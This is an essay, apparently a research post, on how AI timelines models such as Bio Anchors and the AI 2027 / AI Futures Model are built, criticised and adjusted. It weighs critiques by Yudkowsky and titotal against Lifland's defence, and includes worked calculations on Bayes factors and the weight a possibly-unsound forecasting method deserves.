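Alexander defends Bio Anchors against nostalgebraist's complaint that it is a wrapper for Moore's law. He argues that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth first. Given those assumptions, he says, the model does a "useful not-just-assumption-repeating job" of calculating a date.

The meteor is a poor comparison because forecasters agree that a meteor is very unlikely but disagree about hardware, which greatly affects the model's forecast. Alexander argues more convincingly that correcting just two inputs, the growth of compute and of algorithmic efficiency, produces a forecast that would have looked prescient in 2020. Few people who accepted those growth rates would have named a date around 2030 without doing the calculation.

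In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky wrote that readers who had never considered the method had reason to update on it. A commenter answered with a sharper version of nostalgebraist's complaint, saying that the report used a great many assumptions to reach a conclusion weaker than those assumptions, which the commenter called "the opposite of compression".

The commenter has a point about the report's length. Christiano needed only two numbers, the growth rate and 5% per order of magnitude, to explain the middle of a forecast that takes 169 pages. Alexander concedes that nostalgebraist was right that a seemingly complicated model can depend on one or two parameters. His defence therefore applies much better to the short calculation than to the full report.

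Working out an assumption's implications is most useful when someone can check them before the forecast date. Yudkowsky did this with Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years. He noted that this would make algorithms only about 50 times more efficient over the fifteen years to 2021. This implies, absurdly in his view, that researchers in 2006 could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the world's best players.

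Yudkowsky could check Cotra's assumption about efficiency gains only because she had stated it as a number, and later measurements showed that he was right to doubt it. If efficiency tripled every year, it would increase about 14 million times over fifteen years. The threefold rate comes from recent frontier models and may not apply as far back as 2006, but the gap between that result and Cotra's number shows how much this check could have revealed in 2021.

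Modelers can also learn from their own calculations. Kokotajlo pushed his expected date back to 2028 in significant part because of the AI 2027 timelines model. A modeler who had tuned the inputs to match an existing belief would have had no reason to change it.

### Publishing the least bad model

Lifland gave another defence in his 2025 reply to titotal's critique of that model. He called the model the "least bad" timelines model available, and said publishing it let readers see where the team's dates came from and let others criticise it or build on it. He also wanted the model to rest on more data, but thought no model could do so yet without leaving out things that matter.

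Lifland and Kokotajlo awarded titotal $500 for the mistakes titotal's critique had found. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median, but later amended this to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

One commenter replied that forecasts should not be judged only against each other, since the best of several weak models can still be weak. The commenter added that a date gains some support when forecasters with a good record find it plausible and can draw curves to match, but that this is different from extending a measured trend, and readers could easily confuse the two. Lifland admitted that he had hesitated to add a prominent warning about the inputs set by judgment because he feared that many people would then dismiss a forecast he thought informative; the warning appeared in December.

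Disclaimers may not help much. Yudkowsky thought that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty would probably lead readers to give it more authority. In a later discussion of AI 2027, a commenter gave the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity in the 2010s. Its spreadsheet averaged only fifteen of the twenty countries it was meant to cover. Other economists found the error when they tried to reproduce the result, which supports Lifland's case for openness, but by then the paper had influenced policy.

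Titotal proposed instead choosing plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland largely agreed, but said that such plans are hard to choose without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility is. Someone who ignores every model is still acting on an assumption about when advanced AI will arrive. Another suggestion was to use many simple models, including some in which progress slows down, and give AI 2027's model very little weight.

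Lifland's defence works only if outsiders find bad inputs and modelers fix them before too many people rely on the result. Outsiders have done their part well. Titotal found errors in AI 2027, Epoch's researchers corrected DeepMind's scaling law, and Kwa built a simpler rival to the AI Futures Model. The corrections to Bio Anchors came slowly. In 2022, Hobbhahn assumed faster algorithmic progress than Bio Anchors had, but Crox didn't publish a full recalculation of Davidson's similar model until 2025.

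An experiment on readers could test whether the models mislead people in the meantime. One group would see a full model with its caveats, and another would see only the forecasters' dates and a sentence saying that they are judgements. If the first group became much more confident than the second without learning anything that justified it, Yudkowsky's worry would be correct.

### Model output and overall views

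Many modelers give their own view separately from their model's output. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its interactive model's output as the authors' "all-things-considered views", and presents the output as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation might predict.

Along with evidence, the model contains judgement, including the polled inputs and the 5/7 rescaling. The disclaimer therefore separates only what the model covers from what it leaves out, not evidence in the model from judgement in the overall view.

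In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls that her model's 2020 output was "roughly close to my all-things-considered probabilities", because other ways of thinking about the question gave her little reason to depart from it. Readers can't tell from the numbers whether she based her probabilities on the model or chose weights whose result already seemed plausible to her.

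When a forecaster adjusts a model's output, the implied Bayes factor shows how strong the missing evidence would have to be to justify the change. Karnofsky usually gives a probability of 60–65% to something if he would be mildly surprised for it not to happen, but he lowered this to 50% for transformative AI by 2060 because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof. In August 2026 Halstead lowered the AI Futures Model's probabilities for the Automated Coder because they felt too confident to him.

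| Forecast | Before | After | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, transformative AI by 2060 | 60–65% | 50% | 0.5–0.7 |
| Halstead, Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.64 |
| Halstead, Automated Coder by January 2035 | nearly 90% | 80% | about 0.44 |

Karnofsky's adjustment works as a second prior because it is based on a burden of proof, not an observation. If the model's inputs were already cautious, the adjustment would count the same scepticism twice.

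Halstead's adjustment is partly a second prior as well. His figures are consistent with giving 80% of the weight to the model and 20% to a forecast with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035, but other combinations would also fit, and he didn't specify one. He did list his reasons. Two favoured earlier dates. A new evaluation suggested that AI was already as good as human experts at judging which research is promising, and he had come to expect more AI investment than the model assumed. He also thought that unreliable judgement or poor alignment might hold AI coders back, and he allowed for unknown problems that would delay them. The evaluation and the investment figures are evidence that the model didn't include. The allowance for unknown problems is based on evidence only if similar models have usually predicted dates that were too early.

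Lifland appealed to a record of that kind. The AI 2027 model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, so he again set his forecast later than the model's, though by less. Three months later, METR's assessment led the same group to expect that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027, which makes the model's original date of December 2028 look better than his 2030.

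One case can't show whether such adjustments help. If the Automated Coder arrives before 2030, the outcome will favour Halstead's original 70% over his adjusted 60% by a factor of only 1.17. If it doesn't, it will favour the 60% by a factor of 1.33. To find out, forecasters would have to record both numbers for many shorter-term questions and score them separately. If the adjusted numbers scored consistently better, the adjustments would contain information that the models lack.

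### Implausible and still the best available

In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* whether he was right that bad timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. In the discussion that followed, a researcher whose former institute had received some of that money defended Bio Anchors and its successors as "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches" that people had tried. The researcher agreed that the argument was kind of crazy in an absolute sense.

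Another participant asked whether it would be a mistake to change one's mind a lot because of a crazy argument, even the best one available. The participant reasoned that people can produce crazy arguments for any date, so hearing one for 2050 is hardly more likely if 2050 is correct. Such an argument adds detail to one unlikely hypothesis and should barely change the overall distribution.

The defender replied that someone with only vague opinions can learn a lot from a first argument with some connection to reality, even if it contains many errors. The defender added that it would be a mistake to adopt the argument's distribution outright or to ignore other arguments. The defender gave the method a "medium" probability of being a good framework, and thought it should influence people more than their intuitions about how close AI is.

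A small calculation shows what they disagreed about. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the next ten decades a 10% chance. A sound method always picks the right decade, an unsound one picks at random, and s is the chance that the method is sound. After it picks a decade, the probability of that decade becomes:

s + (1 − s) × 10%

The probability rises from 10% to 14.5% if s is 5%, which supports the questioner, and to 55% if s is 50%, which supports the defender. The formula doesn't depend on whether other methods are worse, so the best available method can still deserve almost no weight, but only if s is low.

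Yudkowsky thought it was very low. In the same thread he wrote that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things, and that his 2021 critique was clearly correct in retrospect. One reply noted that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own, including an even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030. Another compared Bio Anchors with forecasts made by other methods. Superforecasters had expected far less spending on training runs than Cotra did, and their forecasts turned out too low. That is good evidence for her spending forecast but has little bearing on whether brains indicate how much compute AI needs.

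The defender identified the Bio Anchors assumption that most needed testing, which is that the gap between natural and artificial designs is roughly the same across fields at any one time. If so, engineers' record against nature in other fields is evidence about how AI compares with brains. The main support for this assumption was an eight-page document comparing a few cases. The defender wanted more cases, a fixed rule for choosing what to compare, and the same comparison repeated for the technology of 1950 and 2000. The defender also wanted a theory explaining why evolution and human engineers should differ by a similar amount in unrelated fields, and why the right comparison is between the sizes of brains and neural networks rather than the computation used to train them.

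A gap that stayed within one or two orders of magnitude across fields and decades would justify a much higher value of s. If the gap varied by ten orders of magnitude, the brain comparison could hardly narrow a requirement distribution that already spans about twenty. The defender doubted that Open Philanthropy should have done this work, because few people could do it and their time was better spent on Davidson's takeoff model.
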